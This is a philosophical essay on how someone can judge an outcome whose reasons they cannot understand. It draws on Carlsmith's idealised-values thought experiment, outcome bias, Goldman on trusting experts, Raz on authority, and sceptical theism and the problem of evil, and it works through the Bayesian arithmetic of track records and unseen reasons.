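# Judging outcomes whose reasons one cannot yet understand, and the role of idealised preferences

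## What is the problem of judging an outcome without knowing its reasons?

People often judge things that others have made or chosen for reasons they cannot follow. A patient looks over a treatment plan, or a concertgoer sits through a new piece that sounds to her like noise. The judge is the person who assesses an outcome without yet understanding the reasons for it, and the agent is whoever produced the outcome for those reasons. The problem is whether the judge's verdict can be fair, and what standard it should meet. A popular proposal in philosophy is based on what the judge would prefer if she knew more and thought better. Another approach starts from how much of the agent's decision she would have to understand. The problem arises in value theory, the study of expertise, and the old debate over whether God could have unseen reasons for permitting evil.

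### The enlarged self and the puppies

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) starts from the idea that what is good for a person depends on what that person would want with full information, meaning knowledge of every fact relevant to a choice. Carlsmith thinks that no human brain could hold so much, though writers tend to picture the informed person as a somewhat better-read version of the actual one. He therefore imagines an extreme case, in which drastic cognitive enhancement has given him full information and a brain the size of a galaxy.

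The enlarged self shows Carlsmith its ideal world, where enormously complex patterns of light bounce between tiny, intricate, mirror-like machines that seem, in some odd sense, to be flowing. The machines compute something that the enlarged self can name but Carlsmith has no concept of. He also has no concept of the format they compute it in, or of what supports and "hedges" the whole. The enlarged self admits that it cannot explain the appeal to him in his present state. It says warily that the thing is a bit like happiness, and mentions an analogy with abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether the thing is conscious, the enlarged self thinks the closest short answer is no.

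Carlsmith can now create either this world or a world of happy puppies frolicking in the grass. He can see for himself what is good about the puppies, and he begins to lean towards creating their world. The enlarged self tells him gravely that this choice would be "a mistake of truly ridiculous severity".

This is harder than an argument with a stranger because the enlarged self grew out of Carlsmith's own psychology, and he knows before he chooses that he would come to share its values if he went through the same process. Knowing this doesn't help him much, because it is equally consistent with two opposite explanations. The process might help him recognise something precious, or it might gradually turn him into an alien, whose approval of alien things would be unsurprising and no reason to value them. Carlsmith wonders whether there is even an answer as to which of these has happened.

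### Ignorance of means and ignorance of ends

At first his situation looks like that of a club player who watches a grandmaster give up her queen. The club player cannot see the point of the move, but he knows that the grandmaster wants to win, and he understands why a chess player would want that. His is only an ignorance of means, because all he is missing is the line of play that connects the sacrifice to the win. Sometimes he can resolve it by waiting, since he will recognise checkmate when he sees it.

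Carlsmith cannot see why the thing the machines compute is worth having, so his problem is ignorance of ends. Waiting won't help, because even if the machines run flawlessly for a billion years, he will still see only light and mirrors.

The difference between ignorance of means and ignorance of ends rests on an older distinction in value theory, between instrumental value, which something has because of what it leads to, and final value, which something has for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the distinction with the question of why it is good to help people in need. Helping them is good because it is good that their needs be met, and that may be good because it brings them pleasure. The explanation must eventually stop at something that "just is" good, and everything earlier in the chain gets its goodness from that.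 A judge who is ignorant of means is missing a link in the middle of the chain, while a judge who is ignorant of ends may follow every link and still see nothing good in the last one.

Many philosophers use "intrinsic value" for the value a thing has as an end. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) discusses a reason to call this "final value" instead. In the usage that goes back to G. E. Moore, a thing has intrinsic value if its value depends on its internal properties. If final value can depend on more than those properties, a thing might be worth having for its own sake partly because of its history or its place in somebody's life. Even a careful judge would then miss its value if she inspected only the thing itself.

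Judges cannot always tell which sort of ignorance they have. "A bit like happiness" might mean that the machines serve something Carlsmith already cares about, by a route too long to explain. In that case he is like the club player, but with a much harder position to assess. Or it might mean that "happiness" is the closest word he has, but not a close match.

Examining the parts of the strange world separately won't get Carlsmith far either. Moore's test for value, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, was to imagine a thing existing in complete isolation and ask whether its existence would be good. Carlsmith can't apply this test to something he has no concept of. He could apply it to the light and the mirrors separately, and might find nothing good in either. But Moore also held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. He thought the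 consciousness of a beautiful object has great value, although consciousness and the object have little or none by themselves. Not everyone accepts this principle. If it is true, finding that the parts are worthless does not show that the whole is.

### Outcome, decision and agent

A judge who asks "was that any good?" may be asking about the outcome, about the decision that produced it, or about whether to trust the agent who made that decision. A medical case shows how these questions differ. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked people to consider a 55-year-old man with a heart condition who has had to give up work he enjoyed because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of the people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead, and the man dies.

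The outcome is terrible, but the decision may still have been sound, since the physician had to choose on the odds and many patients would accept them. Suppose, however, that this physician recommends a bypass to everyone with chest pain because the hospital pays him by the operation, a kind of detail that Baron and Hershey left out. His decision for this patient is still defensible, but nobody should let him decide for the next patient.

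In practice, people let their judgment of an outcome affect their judgment of the decision and the person who made it. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable). They rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when it failed, even though the odds were the same in both versions and the instructions reminded them to rate the thinking behind the decision. Across the studies, a good outcome also led people to think the decision maker more competent and made them more willing to let that person decide for them.

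Twenty students is a very small sample, and each of them saw both endings, so many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, reran the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The effect held up, and participants rated the successful decision higher by 0.77 standard deviations in one comparison and 1.1 in the other. Even those who said that outcomes should not count rated it higher, by about 0.64 standard deviations, though the margin of error is wide (0.21 to 1.08).

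Outcomes can sometimes be evidence about decisions. Baron and Hershey distinguish what only the actor knows, what only the judge knows, and what both know. In the bypass case, the judge knows everything the physician knew, plus the outcome, so the outcome has no bearing on how well the physician chose. But when the actor had a good deal of information that the judge lacks, a judge with nothing else to go on may reasonably take a bad outcome as a first sign of a bad decision. Baron and Hershey give space-shuttle accidents as an example.

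Carlsmith seems to be a judge of this second kind, since the enlarged self has nearly all the information. But he can't use the rule of thumb, because he would first have to recognise the result as bad, and he cannot tell whether it is. Baron and Hershey remark in passing that a judge can learn nothing from an outcome about the decision maker's utilities, that is, about how much he wanted each of the possible results. This matters little in a hospital, where everyone wants the patient to live, but it matters a great deal here. A judge who is ignorant only of the agent's means can still infer something about the quality of the decision from its outcome. Ignorance of the agent's ends prevents that inference, which pushes him towards asking how far to trust the agent. A track record can support that trust if judge and agent share an aim, but it is much less clear what the record would show if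 they don't.

### What it would be for the judge to be mistaken

The enlarged self accuses Carlsmith of a mistake. He is presumably not mistaken about what he likes, so what could the mistake be?

Some of the candidates concern reasons. An agent's considered reasons are those she still accepts after careful reflection. Carlsmith describes a woman, Betty, who feels passionately about a cause but would reject the feeling if she knew it came from a wish to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in with her peers. Her reasons for supporting the cause are therefore not considered ones. The enlarged self's reasons presumably are, given how much reflection a brain of that size allows. That makes them stable, but it doesn't settle whether they are good reasons, or reasons for Carlsmith.

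Idealised preferences are what someone would prefer after specified improvements in knowledge, reasoning or character. Another of Carlsmith's characters, Denny, is about to buy a grand piano for $10,000. He knows that giving the money to a malaria charity instead would be expected to save several lives. He prefers the piano, but with one improvement, imagining those lives more vividly, he would prefer to donate the money.

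Idealising subjectivism is the view that something has value for a person because the person's idealised self would favour it. The process that turns the actual person into the idealised one is called an idealisation procedure. Carlsmith stresses the word "because" in his own version of the definition. Someone who believes that value exists independently of what people think could also agree that a fully informed person would value the right things, since that person would have discovered what they are. The idealising subjectivist holds instead that the informed person's favouring something is what makes it valuable.

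The opposing view, value realism, holds that some things are valuable whatever anyone's actual or idealised attitudes. Sharon Street (2006), who argues against realism in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, defines it as the view that at least some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. She counts desires, unreflective tendencies and considered judgements among these attitudes. Kirwin (2023), in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, similarly distinguishes accounts on which a person's reasons depend on her desires from accounts on which they depend on an independent source of value in the world.

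Street explains that an antirealist, like a realist, can tell someone that he is wrong about what is valuable. Suppose that you have a reason to do something if you would judge that you do in reflective equilibrium, the state you would reach by adjusting your principles and your particular judgements until they fit together. This is an antirealist view, since it ties your reasons to your attitudes. Yet you could easily have a reason that you don't currently think you have, because your reasons depend on what you would judge on reflection rather than on what you judge today. A realist holds that the truth about your reasons is independent even of those reflective judgements.

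The enlarged self's accusation could be true on both views, but it means something different on each. To a value realist, it means that the world of light and mirrors is better than the world of puppies and that Carlsmith has missed this fact. But the enlarged self could also be wrong about such facts, however big its brain, so Carlsmith should ask whether it is in a position to know them, as he would with any witness.

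To an idealising subjectivist, the accusation means that Carlsmith is departing from what his own improved self would favour. If the enlarged self is that improved self, it cannot be wrong about what has final value for him, because whatever it favours is what has that value. Choosing the puppies is then an error by definition. But a different procedure, starting from the same Carlsmith, might have produced a different enlarged self with a lasting fondness for puppies, and Carlsmith himself doubts that the facts alone determine which procedure is right. So the subjectivist has to ask whether the enlarged self still represents the original Carlsmith, whereas the realist asks whether it knows enough.

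### Two simple answers

Carlsmith has to create one world or the other, and he could follow either of two simple policies. He could judge by what he can see now and choose the puppies, or he could defer to whoever knows more. Deferring means adopting another's verdict because it is theirs, without understanding the reasons for it.

One argument for the first policy is that it relies on the only part of the case Carlsmith need not take on trust. He knows what a happy puppy is and why he would be glad of a world full of them. For the other outcome, he has only the assurance of his enlarged self, and an enlarged self that had gone badly wrong would give the same assurance just as seriously.

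The case for the second policy is that people who rely on their own view of a situation can go wrong by their own standards. In another of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred takes his new puppy, Doggo, to the park to make him happy. Doggo is actually a simple robot without consciousness, built by mischievous aliens. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo's happiness, so he would serve his own values better if he believed the aliens, who do know it. But Alfred's mistake is a factual one about what his trips to the park achieve, and Carlsmith may have no false belief of that sort for the enlarged self to correct.

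## When can a result be checked without understanding it?

Alfred could check what the aliens told him about Doggo by opening Doggo up and finding a motor and some wires. He wouldn't need to know how the aliens had found out. Many verdicts can be checked in this way. The agent's reasons may be far beyond the judge's understanding, but the agent and the judge agree on what success would look like, and the judge can recognise it.

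### Predicting the win but not the moves

Chess is an unusually clear case, because a spectator who knows only the rules can see who has been checkmated. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what he can mean by calling Garry Kasparov a better player than a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. He could predict either man's next move only by looking for the best move himself, so he would guess the same move for both. His belief about Kasparov is a forecast that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won, and the more highly he rates Kasparov, the more probability he puts on those positions.

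His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He cannot predict a single turn, but he confidently predicts that they will arrive. To predict this, he has to believe that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route, and knows the city.

A predictable result can come from unpredictable steps without any intelligence, as a LessWrong reader objected in a comment under *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*. Nobody can predict a single coin toss, but a long run of tosses will come out close to half heads. The forecast for the coins, however, comes from the chances of each toss. A commenter under the forum's copy of *Belief in Intelligence* makes a similar point about a pinball machine, where the chances at each bounce are enough to prove that the ball will reach the bottom. Yudkowsky has no such knowledge of Kasparov's moves, so he bases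 his forecast on what Kasparov is trying to do.

Carlsmith has no such knowledge of his enlarged self. It is as if the friend had skilfully driven him to an address written in a script he cannot read, so he couldn't tell whether he was in the right place.

Even in chess, a spectator who sees that Kasparov won can't conclude that giving up his queen was a good move, because he may have won in spite of it. Over many games she can learn how strong a player he is, but she still learns very little about any particular move.

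### A novice between two experts

The chess spectator only has to wait for the end of the game, but a judge often has to decide before there is any result, and the people who claim to know disagree. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another while remaining a novice. He defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. The novice has no opinions in the field that she trusts enough to test the experts against.

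The philosopher John Hardwig said that a novice's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thinks this is too pessimistic. A novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have her own reasons to think that the expert has good ones. He suggests five sources of such evidence: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who can rate experts (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

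Goldman's examples are factual, such as eclipses and medical treatments. To test his sources of evidence on final value, suppose the concertgoer who hears a new piece as noise is deciding which of two critics to believe. Hale and Weiss agree about every note and about how the composer put the piece together, but Hale thinks it is worth hearing for its own sake, and Weiss thinks it is clever and worthless.

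The novice could start with the experts' arguments. Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" if the novice can't assess its truth and "exoteric" if she can. Experts' arguments are full of esoteric statements, so she can seldom check the reasoning herself. But she can watch how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the best explanation may be that the first knows more. Goldman warns that this inference is delicate, because a well-coached witness can also sound quick and fluent.

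If Hale wins every exchange about the structure of the piece, the concertgoer has some reason to think that he understands it better than Weiss does. Weiss can concede all of this, because he disputes that such a structure is worth hearing. She may be able to catch one of them in a contradiction. For example, if Weiss dismisses the piece for a feature he praised in another last week, that would count against him as a guide. But two critics can both be consistent and still disagree about what is worth having, and then watching them argue won't help her much.

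Perhaps she should count heads. Goldman asks what the novice should do if one of the experts is a guru, whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone, and this is so even though each of them is exactly as reliable as he is. Goldman shows why with some probability theory. Suppose that an expert, X, believes a claim H. How far this should move the novice depends on how much likelier X is to believe H if it is true than if it is false. If another expert, Y, agrees with X, the novice should multiply that ratio by a further one:

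P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y is a blind follower, both of these probabilities are 1, so his agreement adds no evidence. It also adds none if Y follows X only 80% of the time, as long as he does so equally often whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" of X. Y's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

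Suppose that most critics side with Hale. If they all learned their taste from the same few teachers, their agreement may just reflect what those teachers liked. Even if they formed their views separately, the concertgoer needs some reason to think that a few of them would have disagreed if the piece were worthless. Astronomers who wrongly predict an eclipse find out when it doesn't happen, but it is much less obvious what would correct a critic who was wrong about what is worth hearing. A value realist can answer that the critics respond to the real merit of the piece, but must then explain how they detect it. An idealising subjectivist can say that the critics show her what well-informed listeners come to favour, though this bears on what is valuable for her only if she would come to favour the same things.

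Credentials have a similar weakness. Goldman points out that they also rest on agreement, since examiners pass the candidates who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. A conservatoire diploma is good evidence that Hale can hear patterns the concertgoer can't, because people can test for that. But if Hale's teachers also taught him which patterns are worth hearing, the diploma shows that he learned what they taught, and the concertgoer still has to ask whether they were right.

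The critics' interests are easier to examine. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice can use a fact like this without knowing any pharmacology, and the concertgoer needs no musical training to discount Hale's praise if the composer is paying him. But after ruling out critics who are bribed or boastful, she may be left with two sincere ones. She might suspect that Hale is biased because he has devoted thirty years to this sort of music, but if the music is as good as he thinks, recognising its quality would explain his devotion. Later trials can show whether enthusiasm for a cancer drug was justified, but to tell whether Hale's devotion reflects bias or insight, the concertgoer would already have to know whether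 the music is good.

### The eclipse in Santa Fe

Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. She can sometimes tell whether an expert's past answers were right even if she couldn't assess them when they were given, because a statement is esoteric only from a certain standpoint. His example is the claim that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2000, only an expert could do better than guess whether it was true, but on the day itself anyone in the street in Santa Fe can look up and see. If someone's claims of this kind keep turning out true, a novice can infer that the person has some special way of knowing, even if she has no idea what it is.

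A novice can check a repair in the same way. She may have no idea what was wrong with her air conditioner, but she can tell afterwards that the room is cold. Goldman also thinks that a few verified experts can support trust in many others, because they train and can vouch for other people. He acknowledges that checking experts is not always practical, since a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up the expert witnesses' records.

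Hale's claim can't be checked by looking at the sky on a given date, as the prediction of an eclipse can. He might predict that orchestras will still play the piece in fifty years, which could be checked, but that is a prediction about orchestras. The closest equivalent would be the concertgoer's own later opinion. Suppose Hale tells her she will love the piece once she has studied it with him for a year, and she does. Has she now seen for herself that he was right?

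The people in Santa Fe will see the eclipse with ordinary eyesight, which the astronomer who predicted it has not affected. But the concertgoer needs a year of training from Hale himself. If that year would have made her love the piece whether or not it was any good, she has become a non-discriminating reflector of Hale, and her approval adds no evidence to his. It would be more encouraging if she finished the year loving some of the pieces he recommended and disliking others, because her reactions would then depend at least partly on the music and not just on Hale's opinion of it.

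### Following a directive without seeing the point

Besides choosing whom to believe, the judge may have to decide whether to do what someone tells her when she can't see the reason for it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of when she should, which he called the normal justification thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) quotes it in full. On Raz's view, the normal way to establish that Ann has authority over Ben is to show that some reasons apply to Ben independently of her directives, and that he is likely to comply with those reasons better by accepting her directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow the reasons directly.

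*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) discusses a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member may see nothing wrong with an inflatable slide, but she wants the marina to run well, and the board is better placed to weigh the risks. She should follow the rule if she is likely to do better by her own reasons when she follows the board's rules than when she judges each case herself. Raz calls a reason like this rule opaque, because a complete statement of it doesn't show what is good about the action. She also isn't supposed to weigh the rule against her own reasons for wanting a slide. The rule replaces those reasons, because the board was meant to take them into account already.

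Raz also requires that the board base its rules on reasons that already apply to the members, and that the matter be one where it is better for a member to get things right than to decide for herself. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that the thesis, as a theory of authority, offers reasons of the wrong kind. For example, an investor who would do better to obey her stockbroker in everything seems to have a good reason to listen to him, but this hardly gives him a right to her obedience. A judge doesn't need to settle that dispute, since she only wants to know when it is sensible to rely on somebody.

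As worded, the thesis could license following someone's judgement about ends. It concerns the reasons that apply to a person, whether or not the person recognises them, and Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, describes Raz as a realist about reasons. If the machines of light really are worth more than the puppies, and this gives Carlsmith a reason to create the machines, he might comply with his reasons far better by obeying his enlarged self.

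But he would have to know that. Kirby and Placani both quote Raz's revised account in *The Problem of Authority* (2006) as holding that people must be able to know that an authority meets the conditions. Otherwise they could only obey the right authority by luck. Kirby thinks this requirement conflicts with other parts of Raz's work, particularly his view that governments may promote what is truly good. Even if Kirby is right, an authority that Carlsmith cannot recognise is no use to him when he has to choose.

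The yacht club member can see whether the marina is orderly and whether anyone has been hurt, but Carlsmith has no comparable results to check. Placani argues that the requirements of reason can be too vague for people to settle whether an authority has helped them meet those requirements better. Carlsmith's position is worse, since he has no concept of the thing he would be promoting. The requirement that getting things right matter more than deciding for oneself is also harder to meet when the decision is about ends. As Kirby explains, Raz thinks that people partly create what is valuable in their own lives by choosing projects and relationships. A person who let a board choose all of them might lose something even if the board chose well. Many philosophers also find it odd to take a moral conclusion wholly on trust, however reliable the adviser.

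Placani also argues that satisfying the normal justification thesis justifies a person in acting as if an authority were legitimate, but doesn't show that the authority is legitimate. In the same way, the member can leave her slide at home without forming any opinion about slides. That is fine for someone who only has to act, but a judge who has to say whether the outcome is good needs a belief about it, which obedience doesn't give her.

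### Ten correct verdicts

Even ten checked verdicts can be strong evidence of an adviser's reliability. Suppose that an adviser gives yes-or-no verdicts, and the judge thinks it equally likely that he is right 90% of the time or 50% of the time, as he would be by tossing a coin. She checks ten verdicts that he had no part in selecting, and all ten are correct. If his successes are independent of one another, the chance of this is 0.9^10, or about 35%, if he is right 90% of the time, and 0.5^10, or about 0.1%, if he is right 50% of the time. The record is therefore 1.8^10, or about 357, times as likely if he is right 90% of the time. Since the judge began with even odds, she should now be about 99.7% confident that he is. If one of the ten verdicts had been wrong, the odds would still have been about 40 to 1.

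Real records can be even stronger evidence. Goldman points out that experts often answer questions that have a huge number of possible answers, such as which of tens of thousands of medicines will help a patient. If a guesser would be right only one time in ten, ten correct answers favour the better adviser by 9^10 to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1.

Suppose the ten verdicts were about whether bridges would hold and whether medicines would work, and the adviser's next verdict is that the world of light is worth more than the world of puppies. The judge can't apply her odds of 357 to 1 directly to this verdict. She needs to distinguish his reliability on the kind of question she has checked from his reliability on questions about what is worth wanting. Suppose she also starts with even odds on whether he is right 90% or 50% of the time about value. How she should change those odds in light of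 his record depends on how strongly she thinks the two abilities are correlated.

She should be 99.7% confident that he is reliable about value too if she thinks the two abilities are the same, and stay at her initial 50% if she thinks they are unrelated. Suppose she takes a view in between, giving him a 60% chance of being reliable about value if he is reliable about bridges and a 40% chance if he isn't. Then ten successes bring her to 59.9%. Another thousand successes with bridges could never take her past 60%, because they would only add to her near-certainty that he is reliable about bridges.

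So she must also assume that whatever makes the adviser right in the cases she can check makes him right about ends. This is sometimes plausible, because many bad judgements about value come from factual mistakes like Alfred's or from careless reasoning, and an adviser who is reliable about bridges may make fewer of both. But skill at achieving an aim seems to carry over fairly easily to other aims. Kasparov, for example, would presumably be very good at losing at chess if he wanted to lose. A long record of helping people achieve their aims is mostly a record of finding effective means, and it could be flawless even if the adviser had no idea which aims were worth pursuing.

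Suppose the judge instead checks the adviser's verdicts about value. The adviser tells her ten times that she will be glad to have taken something up, and she is glad every time. This is an excellent record of predicting what she will like. To treat it as evidence about what is worth liking, she would have to assume that she would have been less likely to end up glad if the thing had been worthless. That assumption would be false if, for example, she had taken a drug that made her glad of everything.

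So a judge who doesn't understand an agent's reasons can still say whether he achieved an aim she shares and, after enough cases, how good he is at achieving aims of that kind. She can often find out whether he is honest and whether he contradicts himself. She can reasonably follow his directives when she has seen that doing so serves her own reasons. She can also judge the parts of an outcome that she understands. If the machines of light had to be built on the puppies' meadow, Carlsmith would understand the loss of the meadow even though he couldn't say what good the machines did.

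She can't conclude from any of this that the agent's end is worth having unless she adds an assumption that his record doesn't support by itself. She can't yet condemn the end either, because she has found only that she can see nothing good in it. Whether that is evidence that nothing good is there is a separate question.

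## If I can see no good reason for something, is that evidence that there is none?

Carlsmith looked at the world of light and mirrors and could see nothing good in it. How strong this is as evidence that there was nothing good depends on how likely he was to notice something good if it had been there. Philosophers of religion have argued for decades about a similar inference, from seeing no good reason for God to allow a great deal of suffering to concluding that there is none. Those who distrust the inference are called sceptical theists. The name is a little misleading because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* points out, an atheist can consistently think that people are bad at guessing what God's reasons would be.

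### The fawn in the forest fire

The American philosopher William Rowe published the best-known case in 1979. Lightning starts a forest fire that burns a fawn horribly. In *Friendly Atheism, Skeptical Theism, and the Problem of Evil*, Rowe (2006) says that the fawn suffers for five days before it dies. He adds that nothing else he wrote got nearly as much attention as this case.

His argument has two premises. The first is that God, if he exists, would permit an evil only if permitting it was necessary to achieve a greater good or avoid something worse. The second is that permitting the fawn's suffering was not necessary for either purpose. If both premises are true, God does not exist.

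Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Rowe supports it by arguing that none of the usual explanations of suffering fits the fawn's case. Nobody thinks fawns have free will, so the pain was not the result of a free choice by the fawn. It is also hard to believe that five days of agony improved the fawn's character. After much thought, it seems that no good would justify permitting this suffering, and Rowe takes that as a reason to believe that none would.

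Stephen Wykstra later called this last step a "noseeum" inference, after a biting insect that is usually too small to see. He objected that a reason, like the insect, can exist without our seeing it.

### Looking for germs on a needle

Wykstra (1984), in *The humean obstacle to evidential arguments from suffering*, had already proposed a condition that such inferences must meet, the "Condition of Reasonable Epistemic Access" (CORNEA). Someone who sees no X may claim that there appears to be no X only if she can reasonably believe that she would probably have noticed X if it had been there. Rowe therefore needs a reason to think that a good which justified the fawn's suffering would be "seeable", Wykstra's word as quoted in *Evidential Arguments from Evil*.

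A doctor drops a needle on the floor, looks it over and says it is free of bacteria. Even if his eyesight is good, looking gives him no reason to say this, because a needle covered in bacteria would have looked the same. He could reasonably say there was no mud on it, because he would have seen mud.

Wykstra compared people looking for God's reasons to the doctor looking for bacteria, and to a month-old infant who doesn't know why its parents let it suffer certain pains. According to *Some Things Are Worth Dying For* (2006), he called one claim the "linchpin" of his critique, namely that unseen goods are just what we would expect if God exists.

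The comparison relies on foresight as well as intelligence. Wiser parents tend to plan further ahead, so more of their aims lie in a future the infant can't yet imagine. An infant with very far-sighted parents might therefore understand less of why they act as they do than an infant with careless parents would.

Rowe answered that loving parents who can't explain an operation to a small child still stay by the bed and comfort the child. If God had reasons that he couldn't explain to us, we should at least expect him to offer some comfort, but many people suffer without any sign of it.

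Wykstra replies by comparing morality with the physical world instead. Most of the physical world's workings lie well below the surface, so a creator of that world might have made its moral workings just as hard to find. Other sceptical theists say that God's silence may itself serve some good that we cannot see. This second reply is consistent, but it is less convincing because one could give it in response to any complaint about how God behaves.

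Even if Wykstra is right about God, the infant comparison shows only what to expect from a wise and loving agent, and gives the infant no evidence that its parents are like that. We are confident that parents usually have reasons for taking a baby to be vaccinated because we have been parents, or at least have grown up and learned what vaccination is for. Carlsmith has no such outside view of his enlarged self. It does speak to him, and might even comfort him, but that doesn't show that it is wise and loving, since kidnappers also speak soothingly to children.

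In *Cornea and Inductive Evidence*, McBrayer (2009) raises a problem for CORNEA itself. Suppose a day care centre has told you every day for three months that your daughter slept at nap time, so at nap time today you conclude that she is asleep. If she were awake, those reports would still have been the same. CORNEA therefore seems to rule out this sensible conclusion, along with many others that people draw from past experience.

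To repair the condition, Wykstra and his co-author Perrine read it as requiring that the evidence be less than 50% probable on the assumption that the belief is false. They argue that this allows ordinary conclusions from experience. It might do so in the nap case because, of all the children who are awake at nap time on a given day, very few have slept through every nap for three months. They also limit the condition to evidence that someone offers as strong enough to move a person from having no opinion to believing something, which is how Rowe offered his.

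### Starting from even odds

Once the condition is stated in terms of probabilities, we can calculate how much it matters. Suppose a judge initially thinks an outcome is as likely as not to have a good reason behind it. She looks for the reason and sees none.

Suppose that 100 of 200 such outcomes have good reasons and 100 don't. If she would see a good reason 90% of the time when there is one, she misses ten of them. She also sees no good reason in the 100 cases that have none. Ten of the 110 cases in which she sees no good reason therefore have one, so seeing none lowers the probability that there is one from 50% to about 9%. But if she would see a good reason only 1% of the time when there is one, she misses 99. She then sees no good reason in 199 cases, 99 of which have one, so the probability falls only to 49.7%.

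In general, if p is the probability she gives to there being a good reason before she looks, and s is the chance that she would see it if it existed, then by Bayes' theorem

P(reason, given that she sees none) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

The result depends heavily on how confident she already was that there was a good reason, as the last column shows for a judge who started at 90%.

| Chance of seeing a reason that exists | Probability of a reason, starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
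|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 10% | 47% | 89% |
| 1% | 49.7% | 89.9% |

Every figure is lower than the one the judge started with. In *Sceptical Theism and Evidential Arguments from Evil*, Almeida and Oppy (2003) use this result against Wykstra's original position that knowing about suffering "should not in the least reduce our confidence" in God's existence. If there is no reason, we are certain not to find one. So unless we were already certain to find none, failing to find one makes it at least slightly more likely that there is none.

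Almeida and Oppy also imagine astronomers discovering a billion inhabited planets in our galaxy, on which trillions of intelligent beings live in unrelieved misery, and then finding the same in millions of other galaxies. Nobody can think of any good that this might serve. Almeida and Oppy find it very hard to believe that the discovery would be no evidence against the existence of a perfect being, as Wykstra's original view implies. Wykstra gave up that view. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that he came to call his old claims "reckless" and to accept that evil is evidence for atheism, though not strong enough to justify believing it.

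Almeida and Oppy's proof is sound if "finding" a reason means finding a real one. But a judge can think she sees a reason when there isn't one. If she would invent a reason for 1% of pointless outcomes and detect 1% of real reasons, then seeing none is no evidence either way. When her chance of detecting a real reason is this low, an ordinary amount of wishful thinking is enough to cancel the evidence.

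The right-hand column of the table matters because someone may have other grounds for trusting the agent. Almeida and Oppy accept that a theist who is confident for other reasons that God exists may infer that the fawn's suffering serves some unknown good, and they call this a perfectly satisfactory response to Rowe. They object only to the claim that human limitations are enough to block Rowe's inference whatever else a person believes.

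### One unexplained evil or very many

The fawn is one of an enormous number of cases. A judge who would see only 1% of good reasons learns almost nothing from failing to see one in a single case, but many such failures can add up. This is clearest if the agent has good reasons either for everything or for nothing, and the judge's chances of seeing them are independent across cases. If she starts out 50% confident that the agent has good reasons, a hundred failures lower her confidence to about 27%, and five hundred lower it to below 1%.

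*Moderately Sceptical Theism and the Problem of (the Sheer Quantity of) Evil* develops a new Bayesian argument from the quantity of evil. The argument is directed at moderate sceptical theists, who want enough doubt to answer Rowe without doubting everything else. The paper concludes that they cannot accept any of the ways of softening the argument.

Perrine and Wykstra reply that further observations of the same kind can stop counting against a theory. Sunrises are evidence against the theory that the earth goes round the sun only if the theory says that the same side of the earth always faces the sun. Once astronomers have replaced that version with one on which the earth spins, another thousand sunrises make no difference. Similarly, unexplained evils may count against a God who usually shows his reasons but not against one who usually doesn't.

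For example, suppose the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent has no good reasons, a 25% chance that it has good reasons she would see half the time, and a 25% chance that it has good reasons she would never see. If she fails once to see a good reason, the chance that the agent has good reasons falls from 50% to 43%. After ten failures, it is just over 33%. Further failures would barely change it, because almost all of the remaining chance comes from the case in which she would never see the reasons.

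So Perrine and Wykstra are right that the evidence can run out, but in this example the judge has still lost a third of her original confidence. How much she loses depends on how likely she initially thought it was that good reasons would be permanently hidden. If she thought this unlikely, adopting the idea later just because it fits what she has seen does not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares such moves to adding epicycles to a theory on which Mars orbits the earth. To avoid this, sceptical theists have to argue that hidden reasons are plausible in any case, or that they are to be expected from God.

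### Are the goods we know of a fair sample?

Rowe later changed his argument so that it no longer relied on how things seem. He argued that none of the goods we know of would justify permitting the fawn's suffering, and inferred that no good at all would. People usually generalise this way. A gardener who has grown many varieties of hot pepper and has never seen one flower in early spring may reasonably conclude that hot peppers don't flower then. But if she has only grown habaneros, she shouldn't conclude much about hot peppers in general.

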